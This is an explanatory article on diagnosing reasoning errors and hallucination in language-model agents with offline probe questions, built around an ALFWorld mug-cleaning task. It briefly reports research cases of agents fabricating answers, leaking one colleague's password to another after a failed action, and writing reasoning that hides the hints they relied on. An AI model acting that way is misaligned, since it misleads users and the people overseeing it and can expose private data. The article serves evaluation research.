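# Diagnosing Reasoning Errors and Hallucination in Language Models with Offline Probe Questions

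## What an offline probe is and what counts as a hallucination

An offline probe is a question with a known answer that a researcher asks a language model about a fixed situation to find out which part of the model's reasoning fails. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also make the decisions in software agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. When an agent fails, people often blame hallucination, the tendency of these models to state false things. Researchers can use probes to check whether that diagnosis is correct.

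ALFWorld is a text game on which researchers test agents. One of its household tasks is to "put a clean mug in coffeemachine". A prompt from *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the room for one such task, listing six cabinets, three countertops, a fridge, a sink basin, a coffee machine and many other objects. Suppose the agent picks up a dirty mug from countertop 2 and, while still at the countertop, issues the command to clean it in the sink. The game returns "Nothing happens." because the agent has to be at the sink first. The agent then carries the dirty mug to the coffee machine.

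There are at least four possible explanations. The model may have misread the failure message and concluded that the mug was clean. It may have made up an event, such as an earlier trip to the sink. It may lack the knowledge that the sink cleans mugs in this game. Or it may have all the facts right and still choose the wrong next step. Clearer failure messages might prevent the misreading, but they wouldn't help a model that chooses the wrong step despite having the facts right.

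The final score can't distinguish between these explanations. If the agent puts the dirty mug in the coffee machine and stops, it gets zero whichever explanation is true. If it turns back at the machine, washes the mug and returns, it gets full marks, and the score doesn't show the mistake. Asking the model separate questions about that moment can help narrow down the explanation. Did the last command change anything? Is the mug clean? Does the task call for a clean one? Which fixture cleans a mug? A model that gets only the last question wrong has a different problem from one that gets all four right but still heads for the coffee machine.

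### The parts of a run

A language model agent is a model running in a loop. The model receives a goal and a first observation, then produces reasoning and an action. A program carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. The full record of one task is called a trajectory. *State-OPD* (2026), a paper on training small agents with the help of larger ones, represents a trajectory as (g, o₀, r₀, o₁, r₁, …, oₜ), where g is the goal, each o is an observation, and each r is a response containing reasoning and an action.

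A decision state is what the agent has before it at one step: the goal, the rules, the history and the available actions. *State-OPD* proves that including the model's own earlier reasoning in the history adds no information about the true state of the environment, provided that the agent affects the environment only through its actions and that every reaction of the environment shows up in an observation. In symbols, p(ξ | h) = p(ξ | s), where ξ is the hidden state of the environment, h is the history with the reasoning and s is the same history without it. The right answer to a question such as "is the mug clean?" is therefore the same with or without the reasoning.

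The model's behaviour may well differ, though. In one ALFWorld experiment from the same paper, a 32-billion-parameter model took over runs that a 4-billion-parameter model had begun. Deleting the smaller model's reasoning from the record raised the larger model's success rate by 0.8 percentage points when it took over early and by 20.3 points when it took over late. Probe writers therefore have to choose between leaving the old reasoning in, which recreates what the agent faced, and taking it out, which tests whether the model can read the record without it.

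A probe tests one fact or one inference about a decision state. It is offline when the situation is a recording or a generated scene that stays the same whatever the model replies. The known answer, or ground truth, must come from a source other than the model under test, such as a simulator, a solver, a database or a document that someone has checked. ALFWorld is convenient here because a planning program can work out the shortest plan to the goal from any state. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, graded 1,590 single decisions this way. They scored each action by counting one step for the action itself plus the steps in the shortest plan from the resulting state. From countertop 2, walking to the sink scores 4 (walk, wash, walk to the coffee machine, put the mug in). Walking to the coffee machine first scores 5, one step worse, because the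 agent must then go to the sink and come back.

Freezing the scene makes a test repeatable, but it can change how often a model makes errors. In *HalluWorld*, a benchmark of gridworlds, chess positions and computer terminal sessions, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models the same kind of question on fixed recordings and during live navigation. Live navigation often lowered the error rate of reasoning models, by up to 13.2%, but could raise errors on memory questions and long tasks. An offline answer is therefore evidence of how the model handles the frozen scene, and somewhat weaker evidence of how it behaves in the middle of a run.

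The idea comes from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) wrote questions of this sort about single moments in cooperative games. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) paired factual probes with the next-action question on the same agent states.

### Scores, written reasoning and activations

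A model's score on a whole task can rise while most of its statements about the world remain false, so a high score doesn't show that the model has an accurate picture of its surroundings. Chen and Chen had agents imagine the result of each candidate action before choosing one. This step raised Qwen3.8-27B's completion rate on 134 games from 81.3% to 90.3%, but the things the model imagined finding were really there only 32% of the time.

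Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for probing it, because that reasoning need not reflect how the model reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models relied on a hint in the prompt but mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to models that go on producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An agent that writes "the mug is now clean" may therefore be justifying a choice it has already made, and leaving the mug out of its reasoning would not show that it had overlooked the dirt.

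Written reasoning still has some value. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. With a probe, a researcher avoids the problem of unfaithful reasoning by asking the model for a fact that can be checked, rather than an account of its motives. However, a correct answer of "dirty" doesn't show that the model used that fact when it set off for the coffee machine.

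Interpretability researchers also use the word "probe" for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) to test whether those activations encode, say, that the mug is dirty. An offline probe is instead a question in plain text, so it works on commercial models whose internals are closed to outsiders. However, it captures only what the model states, and the model's internal representations may hold more than its answers reveal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for HalluWorld.

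### Contradicting the context, contradicting the world

Researchers have not agreed on what an output must contradict to count as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. When models began answering questions without a document, researchers started checking the answers against real-world facts instead. The paper illustrates the conflict between these standards with a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its reply is true but contradicts the prompt.

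Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguish faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge. It is a faithfulness hallucination if the model writes that the wash succeeded after the game returned "Nothing happens." It is a factuality hallucination if the model writes that household coffee machines wash the mugs people put in them.

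The unified definition covers both. Whoever runs the test must specify a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, which determines which source to trust when two disagree. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the mug example, the reference world is the simulator's state, the view is the text on the agent's screen, and the game's messages override whatever the model expected.

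For agents, it is better to define a hallucination slightly differently, as something the model asserts or presupposes as fact but that neither the available evidence nor the world supports. Suppose the model says that cabinet 3, which it has never opened, contains a second mug. The claim is a hallucination under both definitions if the mug isn't there, and a lucky guess if it is. The definitions give different results if the model adds that the mug belongs to the owner's daughter. The simulator has no information about ownership, so this claim counts as "unknown" under the unified scheme but as a hallucination under the definition for agents.

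### From false statements to false actions

The definition includes "presupposes" because an agent can act on a falsehood without stating it. For example, an agent that tries to click a Submit button that is not on the page assumes the button is there. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the term "hallucination" to actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent can currently observe. In one recorded case, an agent has to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. Its attempt to switch to the second person's chat window fails, and it sends the second person's password to the first person, whose chat is still on the screen. As in the mug example, the agent proceeds as if a failed action had worked.

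Chen and Chen found the same error in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one decision, the model is at a garbage can where it has just seen the CD it needs. Its forecast for "going" to that garbage can says that it arrives and sees the CD, but the game would return "Nothing happens." The forecast raises the model's rating of the useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, above the 7.34 it had given to picking up the CD. Across all the decisions, the model described 86% of failed actions as though they had taken effect.

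Some wrong actions don't rest on a falsehood, and Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. The boundary is still disputed. Their first category includes actions that violate the task's stated objective, which would seem to cover an agent that knows the mug is dirty and ignores the word "clean". Liu and colleagues' unified definition classes ignoring the goal despite correct beliefs as an instruction-following error, and choosing a poor action despite correct beliefs as a planning error, so neither is a hallucination. This definition is more useful for diagnosis because it reserves "hallucination" for cases where there is a false belief to correct.

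*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), the first survey of the subject, uses the term "hallucination" most broadly. It models an agent as a system that never sees the true state of its environment and keeps updating a belief about it. Errors can enter at any stage of this loop, so the survey names five types of hallucination (reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication) and eighteen causes. Some of its examples fit any definition, such as a call to a travel tool that does not exist, but others fit only a broad one. In one, an agent planning a picnic on a fixed food budget leaves out the step of adding up the costs, which the survey counts as hallucination although the agent has asserted nothing false. The survey also lists a distorted camera lens as a cause.

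The survey is valuable for showing where an agent can go wrong, and its stages are a reasonable guide for choosing probes. It is nearly useless for counting hallucinations, because a category that includes most of an agent's errors can't be used to measure what fraction of them are hallucinations. *LAAF* (2026), a review of failures in language model applications, gives no pooled frequency of hallucination types, on the grounds that the studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains.

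### Six errors with one mug

Finer names help more than a broader one. The examples below all come from the mug task.

| Error | What goes wrong | With the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model asserts something that neither the record nor the room supports | It states that it washed the mug at the sink earlier; it has never been to the sink |
| Misreading | The model gets something in its input wrong | It answers that the cleaning command worked, although the game returned "Nothing happens." |
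| Knowledge gap | The model gets a fact wrong even when the question comes alone | With no game record in front of it, it names the microwave as the fixture that cleans mugs |
| Stale reference | The model treats as current something that used to be true | It places the mug on countertop 2 after picking it up |
| Calculation slip | The model has the right inputs and derives the wrong result | It has opened four of the six cabinets and concludes that three remain |
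| Wrong decision | The facts are right and the action is not | It answers that the mug is dirty and must be clean, then walks to the coffee machine |

The rows overlap because "hallucination" describes the status of a claim, whereas "misreading" and "calculation slip" describe how an answer went wrong. Both kinds of label can apply to the same sentence. For example, a model that misreads the failure message and then writes "the mug is clean" has asserted a falsehood because of a misreading. The stale reference is the hardest case to classify, since the claim is false now but is based on a real entry in the record.

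Studies define hallucination differently. In HalluWorld, 187 of the 529 questions about terminal sessions target stale memory, and a wrong answer to any of them counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of industrial agents, distinguishes claims that contradict the data, references to things that never happened, and faulty logic, but classifies all three as hallucination. The number of rows in the table that qualify ranges from one under a strict definition to nearly all under a loose one. Two studies could therefore agree on what happened in the same hundred failures and still report very different shares of hallucination.

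### Why a wrong answer is not yet a hallucination

Suppose a probe asks whether a mug is "clean" or "dirty", and the model wrongly picks "clean". It may have misread the record, or it may equally have guessed at random, which would have produced the right answer half the time. Because the format gave the model no way to decline, the wrong answer shows only that the model did not supply the fact. To show a hallucination, a researcher needs some sign that the model puts the falsehood forward as fact when nothing compels it to, for instance in a free reply or in an action that makes sense only if the mug is clean.

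HalluWorld's scoring skips this step, so its "hallucination rates" are best read as error rates. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers 18.8% of the time when the benchmark's gridworld rooms appeared as structured lists of objects, and 39.5% of the time when they appeared as drawings made of text characters. The increase more likely came from trouble reading the drawings than from the model inventing more things.

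The benchmark's uncertainty questions are better evidence of hallucination, because the model may reply that it cannot determine the answer. On terminal sessions, even the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and o3, got 23.1% of these questions wrong, mostly by giving a definite answer that the record did not support.

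## Choosing the decision points and the questions

### Whose situations to use

Every decision state includes a history, so a researcher first needs a player for the game. The player can be an expert program, a program that makes mistakes on purpose, or the model under test.

An expert program in ALFWorld finds a mug, washes it at the sink and puts it in the coffee machine. Its records are clean, and every model can be tested on the same ones, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. But the expert never tries to wash a mug at a countertop, so questions based only on its records cannot cover the moment when the agent in the running example went wrong.

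Li and colleagues wanted failures and detours in their records, so they added two worse players. At each step, the first player has a 0.2 probability of taking a random action from the list of possible ones. The chance that it takes no random actions in ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so most of its longer records contain at least one. The second player issues invalid commands and collects the error messages. Only this player could produce the mug example, because ALFWorld doesn't list washing as a possible action until the agent is at the sink.

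A random player's mistakes still differ from a language model's, because a random player that goes to cabinet 5 leaves no explanation. A model may write that it has washed the mug when it hasn't, and that false claim is then part of its input at every later step. In the takeover experiment in *State-OPD*, a larger model did much better once the smaller model's reasoning was removed from the record, which suggests that this kind of text matters. Researchers have to use the model's own runs to include its false claims in the test.

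The drawback of taking positions from each model's own runs is that different models get different questions. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024) had 17 models play one another at eight games and asked them about the positions that came up. One game was Surround, in which each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash. A model that crashes early gets questions mostly about open boards, while a better player also gets questions about the crowded positions that come later. If both answer 60% of their questions correctly, the better player has probably done better than its score suggests. An advantage of live matches over a fixed public set is that the models are unlikely to have seen most of the positions in training.

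A compromise is to collect mistakes from one model and show them to every model being tested. Zhang and colleagues did this for part of MIRAGE-Bench, using decision points from recorded runs of Llama-3.3-70B. The mistakes are realistic and every model gets the same test, but all the models except Llama-3.3-70B are tested on another model's mistakes.

### Do offline states resemble live ones?

Offline tests may use states that the model rarely reaches in live runs. Let e(s) be the probability that the model makes an error in state s, and d(s) the share of its live steps that it spends in that state. Its error rate in live runs is Σ d(s)·e(s), summed over all states. An offline test weights each state by its share of the test set instead of by d(s), so its average can be far from the live error rate even when every e(s) is right. Freezing a scene can also change e(s) itself, as seen in HalluWorld.

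Drawing steps at random from the model's own runs fixes the first problem, at least for the tasks in those runs. For the second, researchers have to compare offline answers with live behaviour. In LLM-Coordination, an early attempt at this, Agashe and colleagues correlated four models' scores on offline questions with their scores in complete games. In Overcooked, a kitchen game in which two cooks make onion soup, game scores correlated strongly with scores on questions about the environment and less strongly with scores on questions about the partner. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, game scores correlated strongly with both.

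This is weak evidence. With four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. The four models also ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, and a stronger model tends to do better at everything, so almost any two tests would have correlated. A more convincing check would test whether a single model fails live in the same kinds of state where it fails offline. Li and colleagues did not run this check, and neither did Zhang and colleagues, who name live evaluation as future work.

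It makes sense to build two sets of decision points, because a shared set that includes noisy play is better for comparing models, while a random sample of a model's own steps is better for explaining why that model fails.

### Picking the moments

Most steps in a household run are routine, such as opening a cabinet, finding nothing and opening the next one. In a random sample, most questions therefore cover steps that hardly any model gets wrong, so researchers have tried several ways of finding more informative steps.

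The oldest way to choose decision points is by hand. Agashe and colleagues picked 66 tricky scenarios, 25 from Overcooked, 28 from Hanabi and 13 from two chase games. They wrote three questions for each, 198 in total: one about the environment, such as the number of some object, one about what the partner intended or needed, and one about the best next action. In Overcooked, a soup takes three onions, cooks for 20 time steps and then needs a plate. In one scenario, the partner is about to put the third onion in the pot, and the model has to work out what to do next.

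GPT-4-turbo, the best model at the time, got more than 80% of the environment questions right but less than 40% of the next-action questions. Those models are long out of date, but the design still shows two drawbacks of hand-picking. With only 66 questions of each type, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The question set also excludes every scenario without a single clear answer, though agents often face such moments. When the agent in the mug task hasn't found a mug yet, any unopened cabinet is a reasonable place to look. Li and colleagues kept moments like this by accepting any answer in a gold set. If the agent hasn't yet seen the objects it needs, every action that reveals an unseen location counts as correct.

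Zhang and colleagues instead looked for risky moments by reviewing failures in existing agent benchmarks, and identified six situations in which agents repeatedly made mistakes. They then edited tasks to create those situations, ran agents on them for tens of steps and sorted the records by hand. After discarding failures with other causes, such as not knowing the software or failing to navigate its pages, they kept the steps at which the model's input contained both the risky situation and enough evidence to avoid the mistake. They saved the whole input at each of these steps as a snapshot.

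OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote parts of the original snapshots to create more of them. In one workplace task, the agent asks a colleague for information, and o4-mini wrote three replies in which the colleague first asks for something the agent can't know. A faithful agent would say that it doesn't know or go back to its user, but many agents made up an answer.

The table shows the share of snapshots on which models hallucinated. The ranges exclude two DeepSeek models that could not process some of the longer snapshots. Zhang and colleagues report two figures for flawed histories, one for each kind of flaw.

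| Risk setting | What the model faces | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | Someone asks a relevant question that the agent has no information to answer | 32.3–49.6% |
| Unexpected transition | An action did not have the effect the agent expected | 20.5–56.4% |
| Unachievable goal | The task sounds reasonable but is impossible in this environment | 41.2–65.0% |
| Ill-specified instructions | The task description is ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 20.3–49.3% |
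| Flawed history, repetitive | The record shows the same action again and again | 22.7–59.1% |
| Flawed history, erroneous | The record contains an action that the environment reported as an error | 18.5–40.4% |
| Pop-up distraction | An advert, survey or notification appears | 0–15.0% |

The mug example belongs in the second row or the sixth, since the washing command had no effect and the game's output showed this. Across all settings combined, the rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. DeepSeek-reasoner had a lower rate, 25.7%, but its run was incomplete.

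The judge for these rates was again o4-mini, which graded each response as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. It agreed with human graders on 75.6% of 160 samples, and two other models did only slightly better, at 76.9%. Because the judge and the human graders disagreed on about a quarter of the samples, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (30.8%) and GPT-4o (33.9%) is too small to mean much. The differences between rows are larger and easier to believe, especially the near-zero rate for pop-ups.

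In GAMEBoT, the model must answer two or three set questions before every move, including routine ones, so nobody has to pick decision points or guess in advance where the model will go wrong. In Surround, the model first reports what is in the four cells next to it, then lists its available moves, and then says whether each leads to a safe path of at least ten empty cells. Programs work out the right answers from the board.

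Asking a model questions during a game can change how it plays. GPT-4o with the GAMEBoT prompt played 20 games of noughts and crosses against GPT-4o with a plain "think step by step" prompt, and won 14, drew one and lost five. The GAMEBoT prompt also contained advice on strategy, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the questions, but it is large enough to matter. Similarly, a model that has just had to state whether its mug is clean may remember to wash it. An offline probe avoids this problem by asking the question in a separate copy of the state, where the answer can't influence the decision.

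### Searching for failures automatically

Hand-picking is slow, so some researchers automate the search. The two systems below search for hard exam-style questions, but the same methods could also work for finding hard decision states in an agent's run.

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched Wikipedia for facts that models get wrong. Their method, SEA, begins with 40 randomly chosen paragraphs. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each one, including rephrasings, and the model under test answers them. A paragraph becomes a seed if the model gets more than half of its questions wrong. The program then retrieves the paragraphs most similar to the seeds, draws 40 of them and repeats the process. It drops seeds that stop leading to new errors. Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions.

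Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, organized the hunt as a tree in which each node is a question that the model has already answered. To decide which branch to extend, the program gives each candidate node v below a parent u the score

p̂(v) + β·√(log N(u) / N(v))

Here p̂(v) is the share of follow-up questions from v that the model failed, N counts how often the program has extended a node, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is larger for branches that have produced more failures, and the second is larger for branches the program has rarely extended. From the chosen node, another language model writes either a question on a new topic or a small variation on the old question. For a household agent, a new topic might be an impossible task, and a small variation might be heating a potato while away from the microwave.

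Deliberately searching for failures is a good way to find out what kinds exist. Huang and colleagues grouped failures by how the model went wrong, then compared those at the edge of each group with similar questions the model got right, to see where the weakness stops. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the search found ten groups, compared with four from existing benchmarks. Someone trying to fix an agent needs a list like this, but measuring how often the agent hallucinates requires a different kind of sample.

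### Why a hunted set cannot show how common failures are

A search for failures raises the error rate by design. Song and colleagues compared their search with random selection, using the same model and encyclopedia. Over the 20 rounds, the model's error rate climbed with the search but barely rose with random selection.

Huang and colleagues ran their own search and two older methods on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the same benchmark of exam questions, MMLU. The model's error rate was 46% with one older method, 67% with the other and 86% with their own search. None of these is the model's error rate on exam questions in general. Across the study's 12 models and five starting benchmarks, the rates range from 31% to 90%, and they reflect the search at least as much as the models.

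Even the ranking of two models can depend on which model's weaknesses the search targeted. When SEA searched for DeepSeek-V3's weaknesses, GPT-4o scored 56.2% on the collected questions and DeepSeek-V3 scored 49.0%. When it searched for GPT-4o's weaknesses, DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.9% and GPT-4o scored 60.3%.

Choosing decision points by searching for moments similar to a known error also distorts the mix of error types, which matters more for hallucination. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in mug tasks, and 20 of them come straight after a failed command. In those 20 steps it makes 10 errors, all because it misread the failure message. In the other 980 it makes 30 errors, all with the facts right. The true error rate is 4%, and misreading causes a quarter of the errors. A program that finds one of the misreadings and looks for similar moments will return mostly steps after failed commands.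 In that collection the error rate is close to 50% and nearly every error is a misreading, so neither figure is a good estimate for the agent's steps as a whole.

MIRAGE-Bench has the same limitation. GPT-4o hallucinated on 59.3% of the snapshots with unachievable goals and on none of those with pop-ups, so its overall rate of 33.9% depends on how many snapshots of each kind the benchmark includes. Zhang and colleagues also removed failures with other causes when they built the set, so the benchmark can't measure what share of an agent's failures are hallucinations.

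It is still possible to concentrate on difficult moments and get a fair estimate, as long as the researcher knows how common each kind of moment is. In the mug example, one could test all 20 steps after failed commands and a random 98 of the other 980. That should give about 10 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. Counting them together gives an error rate of 11% and blames misreading for 77% of the errors. Weighting each group by its share of real steps gives

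0.02 × 10/20 + 0.98 × 3/98 = 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04

which is the true rate, with misreading back at a quarter. This correction doesn't work for an adaptive search, because nobody knows how likely each state was to enter the set, and many states had no chance at all.

Li and colleagues sorted states into groups of this kind, which they call cells, by features such as the length of the history or the distance between the decisive observation and the decision. They aimed for 300 test records in each cell. They warn against using the pooled totals to rank models, because the totals mix very different tasks and probes with different levels of detail. They also treat states from the same game as related when they compute margins of error. Twenty steps from one mug run share a room, a goal and usually the same early mistake, so they carry much less information than twenty steps from twenty runs.

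### Which facts to ask about

After choosing the moments, the researcher has to decide what to ask. Li and colleagues sorted their factual probes into five families. The next table shows how each applies to the moment just after the failed wash at countertop 2.

| Family | Question about the mug run | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the last action | Did the last command succeed, fail or have no effect? | It had no effect |
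| Current state | Where is the agent, and what is it holding? | At countertop 2, holding the mug |
| Progress | Which parts of the task are done? | Finding a mug and picking it up |
| Permission | Can the agent wash the mug from where it is? | No |
| Source of evidence | Which observation shows how the washing attempt ended? | The message "Nothing happens." |

The last family is useful when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. A model might answer that the mug is dirty because mugs usually are, without using the failure message. Asking for the observation behind the answer makes this kind of lucky guess easier to spot.

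The question families need adapting to each domain. For customer-service agents, Li and colleagues asked about fields in a customer's record and whether company policy allows an action. For coding agents, they combined two real changes to a program and ran its tests. They then asked which change had broken a particular test and, to test directly for stale references, whether the evidence on the screen was current or out of date.

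Questions also differ in how much work they require. Reporting the contents of the neighbouring cells in Surround is close to copying, whereas judging whether a move leaves ten free cells takes planning. A model can fail the planning question because it misread the board, so it helps to ask the simple question as well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to break a decision into parts. They could ask only two or three questions per move because the models they tested could handle only limited text.

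Even excellent answers may not explain why a model plays badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 out of 1 on the set questions in Pong, but only 0.12 in the matches, on a scale from −1 to 1. Lin and colleagues watched the recordings and found that the model predicted the ball's position correctly but kept lining up the centre of its paddle with the ball, although it had been instructed to use the corner. Because the game skips frames, the paddle sometimes couldn't stop exactly at the intended position, so it swung back and forth and missed the ball.

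### Checking that the answers settle the action

The probes must cover everything the decision depends on. Otherwise, a model that answers every probe correctly and then chooses the wrong action may have lacked knowledge it needed, rather than decided badly with the knowledge it had. Li and colleagues give a test for this coverage that doesn't involve the model.

Write P(s) for the list of correct probe answers in state s, and G(s) for its gold set. Take a group S of states that have the same goal, the same rules and the same P(s). The probes are sufficient on S if

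⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, over all s in S

At least one action must be correct in all the states of the group. Someone who knew only the probe answers couldn't tell which of these states was the real one, so perfect answers are enough to choose a correct action if and only if the same action is correct in all of them.

Now take two moments from the mug task. In state A the agent has just arrived at the sink with the dirty mug. In state B it has just washed the mug there. Suppose the researcher uses three probes:

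- Where is the agent? At the sink, in both states.
- What is it holding? The mug, in both states.
- Did the last command work? Yes, in both states.

The correct answers to the three probes are the same in states A and B, but G(A) contains only washing the mug and G(B) contains only walking to the coffee machine. The two sets share no action, so the probes fail the test. If a model in state A answers all three correctly and heads for the coffee machine, we can't tell from its answers whether it falsely believes the mug is clean or knows the mug is dirty and makes a bad decision. Adding a fourth probe, "Is the mug clean?", puts A and B in different groups, and each group then has a correct action.

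It isn't enough to compare states two at a time. Imagine a room with three cabinets and an agent that hasn't found a mug yet. It has searched one cabinet and returned to the countertop. The probes cover its location, what it is holding, the result of its last command and how many cabinets it has left to search. The answers are the same whichever cabinet it has searched, but the gold sets differ:

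- After searching cabinet 1, it should go to cabinet 2 or 3.
- After searching cabinet 2, it should go to cabinet 1 or 3.
- After searching cabinet 3, it should go to cabinet 1 or 2.

Any two of these states share a correct action, such as going to cabinet 3 in the first two. But no cabinet is right in all three states, so a model could answer every probe correctly and still be unable to choose the right cabinet. A researcher who checked only pairs of states would wrongly accept this set of probes. Asking which cabinets the agent has searched, instead of how many remain, fixes this.

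In a small artificial world, a program can run the check on every possible state. Li and colleagues built such a world with eight yes-or-no facts and an ordered list of four rules. The correct action is the one attached to the first rule that applies. Only four of the facts affect the rules. The probes cover those four and two of the others, so each set of answers fits four states, one for each combination of the two remaining facts. Those two facts don't affect the rules, so all four states have the same correct action and the probes pass the check.

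Real tasks have too many states for this. A researcher can instead look for counterexamples by changing one fact that no probe covers, such as whether the mug is clean, and working out whether the correct action changes. If it does, a probe is missing, but finding no counterexamples in a sample doesn't prove that the set is complete. The researcher also has to ask about rules that the model's instructions don't explain, such as that the sink cleans mugs, because a model could read the whole scene correctly and still not know what to do with a dirty mug.

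Li and colleagues acknowledge that their standard probes are not sufficient on ordinary benchmark states, so when an agent answers correctly but acts wrongly, the cause may still be a fact that nobody asked about. They wrote a fuller set of about 26 questions for each of 644 ALFWorld states. These cover where the agent last saw each object it still needs, whether it has cleaned, heated or cooled the object in its hand, and which places it has not yet visited.

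However, adding questions also makes an irrelevant wrong answer more likely. If a model answers each of 26 questions correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 26 right in only about 59% of states. Many wrong decisions would then appear alongside a wrong answer, perhaps about a cabinet that had nothing to do with the mug. It is better to remove a question if the set still passes the test without it.

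The question "What should the agent do next?" passes the test on its own, but only because its answer is the action. Agashe and colleagues ask a question of this kind, and Li and colleagues' fuller set includes a similar one about the next sub-goal, such as going to the sink. These questions are worth asking, but a wrong answer may already be a bad decision, so the researcher should score them separately from the questions about facts.

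## Making sure the answers are right

If the answer key to a probe is wrong, a researcher counts a model's correct reading of the scene as a misreading, and perhaps as a hallucination. Answers can come from several sources, each prone to different errors.

| Source of the answer | What it guarantees | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | The answer matches the program that runs the game | The program's record can differ from the text the agent reads |
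| Exact solver or search | The listed actions are the best ones under the given rules and goal | The list may be incomplete, and some problems are too large to solve |
| Database record | The answer matches the stored data | The agent's tools may not reach the data it needs |
| Checked document | Someone found the answer in a text | People misread tables, and some questions have two readings |
| Agreement between experts | Several people reached the same answer | They may share a mistake |
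| One model writes, another filters | Two models accept the answer | They may share a mistake, and the writer may also be under test |

Exact solvers work best on small problems. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) used minimax, which searches every possible continuation of a game, to find all the best moves in noughts and crosses. They left out positions where every legal move is equally good, since any answer would pass. Connect Four has too many continuations for this to be easy, so for that game they reported only how often the models won and how long they lasted.

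Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated fictional companies with sales records, support tickets and call logs for *The Era by Eon Benchmark*. They computed every database answer from the finished records, so an answer such as the number of open sales deals can't disagree with the data. If a question assumed a single winner and two accounts tied, they dropped the question.

Answers that people take from documents need more checking. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the 1,082 entries in a set of questions about long PDFs. In 26 cases the recorded answer was wrong. One gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, but it should have been negative because the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62. In 38 other cases the question was ambiguous or contained a mistake.

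Experts can do badly on hard material even in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports, including some hidden test claims whose status the researchers already knew. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of those claims contained a planted error, so the score mostly measures how often the specialists caught the errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI systems challenged the existing labels with evidence and the specialists judged the disputes. Some of that gain may have come from the AI systems getting stronger from round to round. Still, it makes sense to show reviewers the evidence for a probe's answer instead of asking them to find it themselves.

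In the Wikipedia search by Song and colleagues, the answer key was the answer GPT-4o gave when it wrote each question. Human reviewers approved all 1,000 questions they sampled. But GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so if it misunderstood a paragraph the same way both times, its wrong answer would be marked correct and other models' correct answers would be marked wrong.

Using a different model as a checker reduces this problem. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long real-world conversations, a model that had no part in building the questions checked all 1,533 entries, and people then compared its objections with the source. As a result, the builders replaced 19 answers, removed unsupported parts from another 129 and withdrew 67 entries. The checker's work also needed review, because its first instructions described one type of answer incorrectly.

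### What the agent could have known

Even an accurate answer is unfair to grade against if the agent had no way to know it. Suppose the only mug is in cabinet 5, which the agent hasn't opened. A planner that can see the whole game would count only a move to cabinet 5 as correct, so a model that sensibly tried cabinet 2 would appear to have chosen badly. Likewise, if a probe question is where the mug is, "cabinet 5" would be a lucky guess, and the right answer is that the agent hasn't seen the mug yet.

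Li and colleagues therefore built a map for each state from the agent's observations so far, and computed the first moves of all the shortest plans on that map. They treated the best move as known only if it stayed the same whether they assumed the unseen squares were free, assumed they were blocked, or used the true map. Otherwise, they counted any exploring move as correct.

A database can contain a fact that the agent can't reach. Gruenbaum and colleagues checked for this by reading the facts back through the same tools the agent would use. One early question required matching recorded calls to customer contacts. The stored data linked them by an internal number that the call system never showed, so the agent couldn't match them. The researchers now link calls to customers through email addresses, which are visible in both systems.

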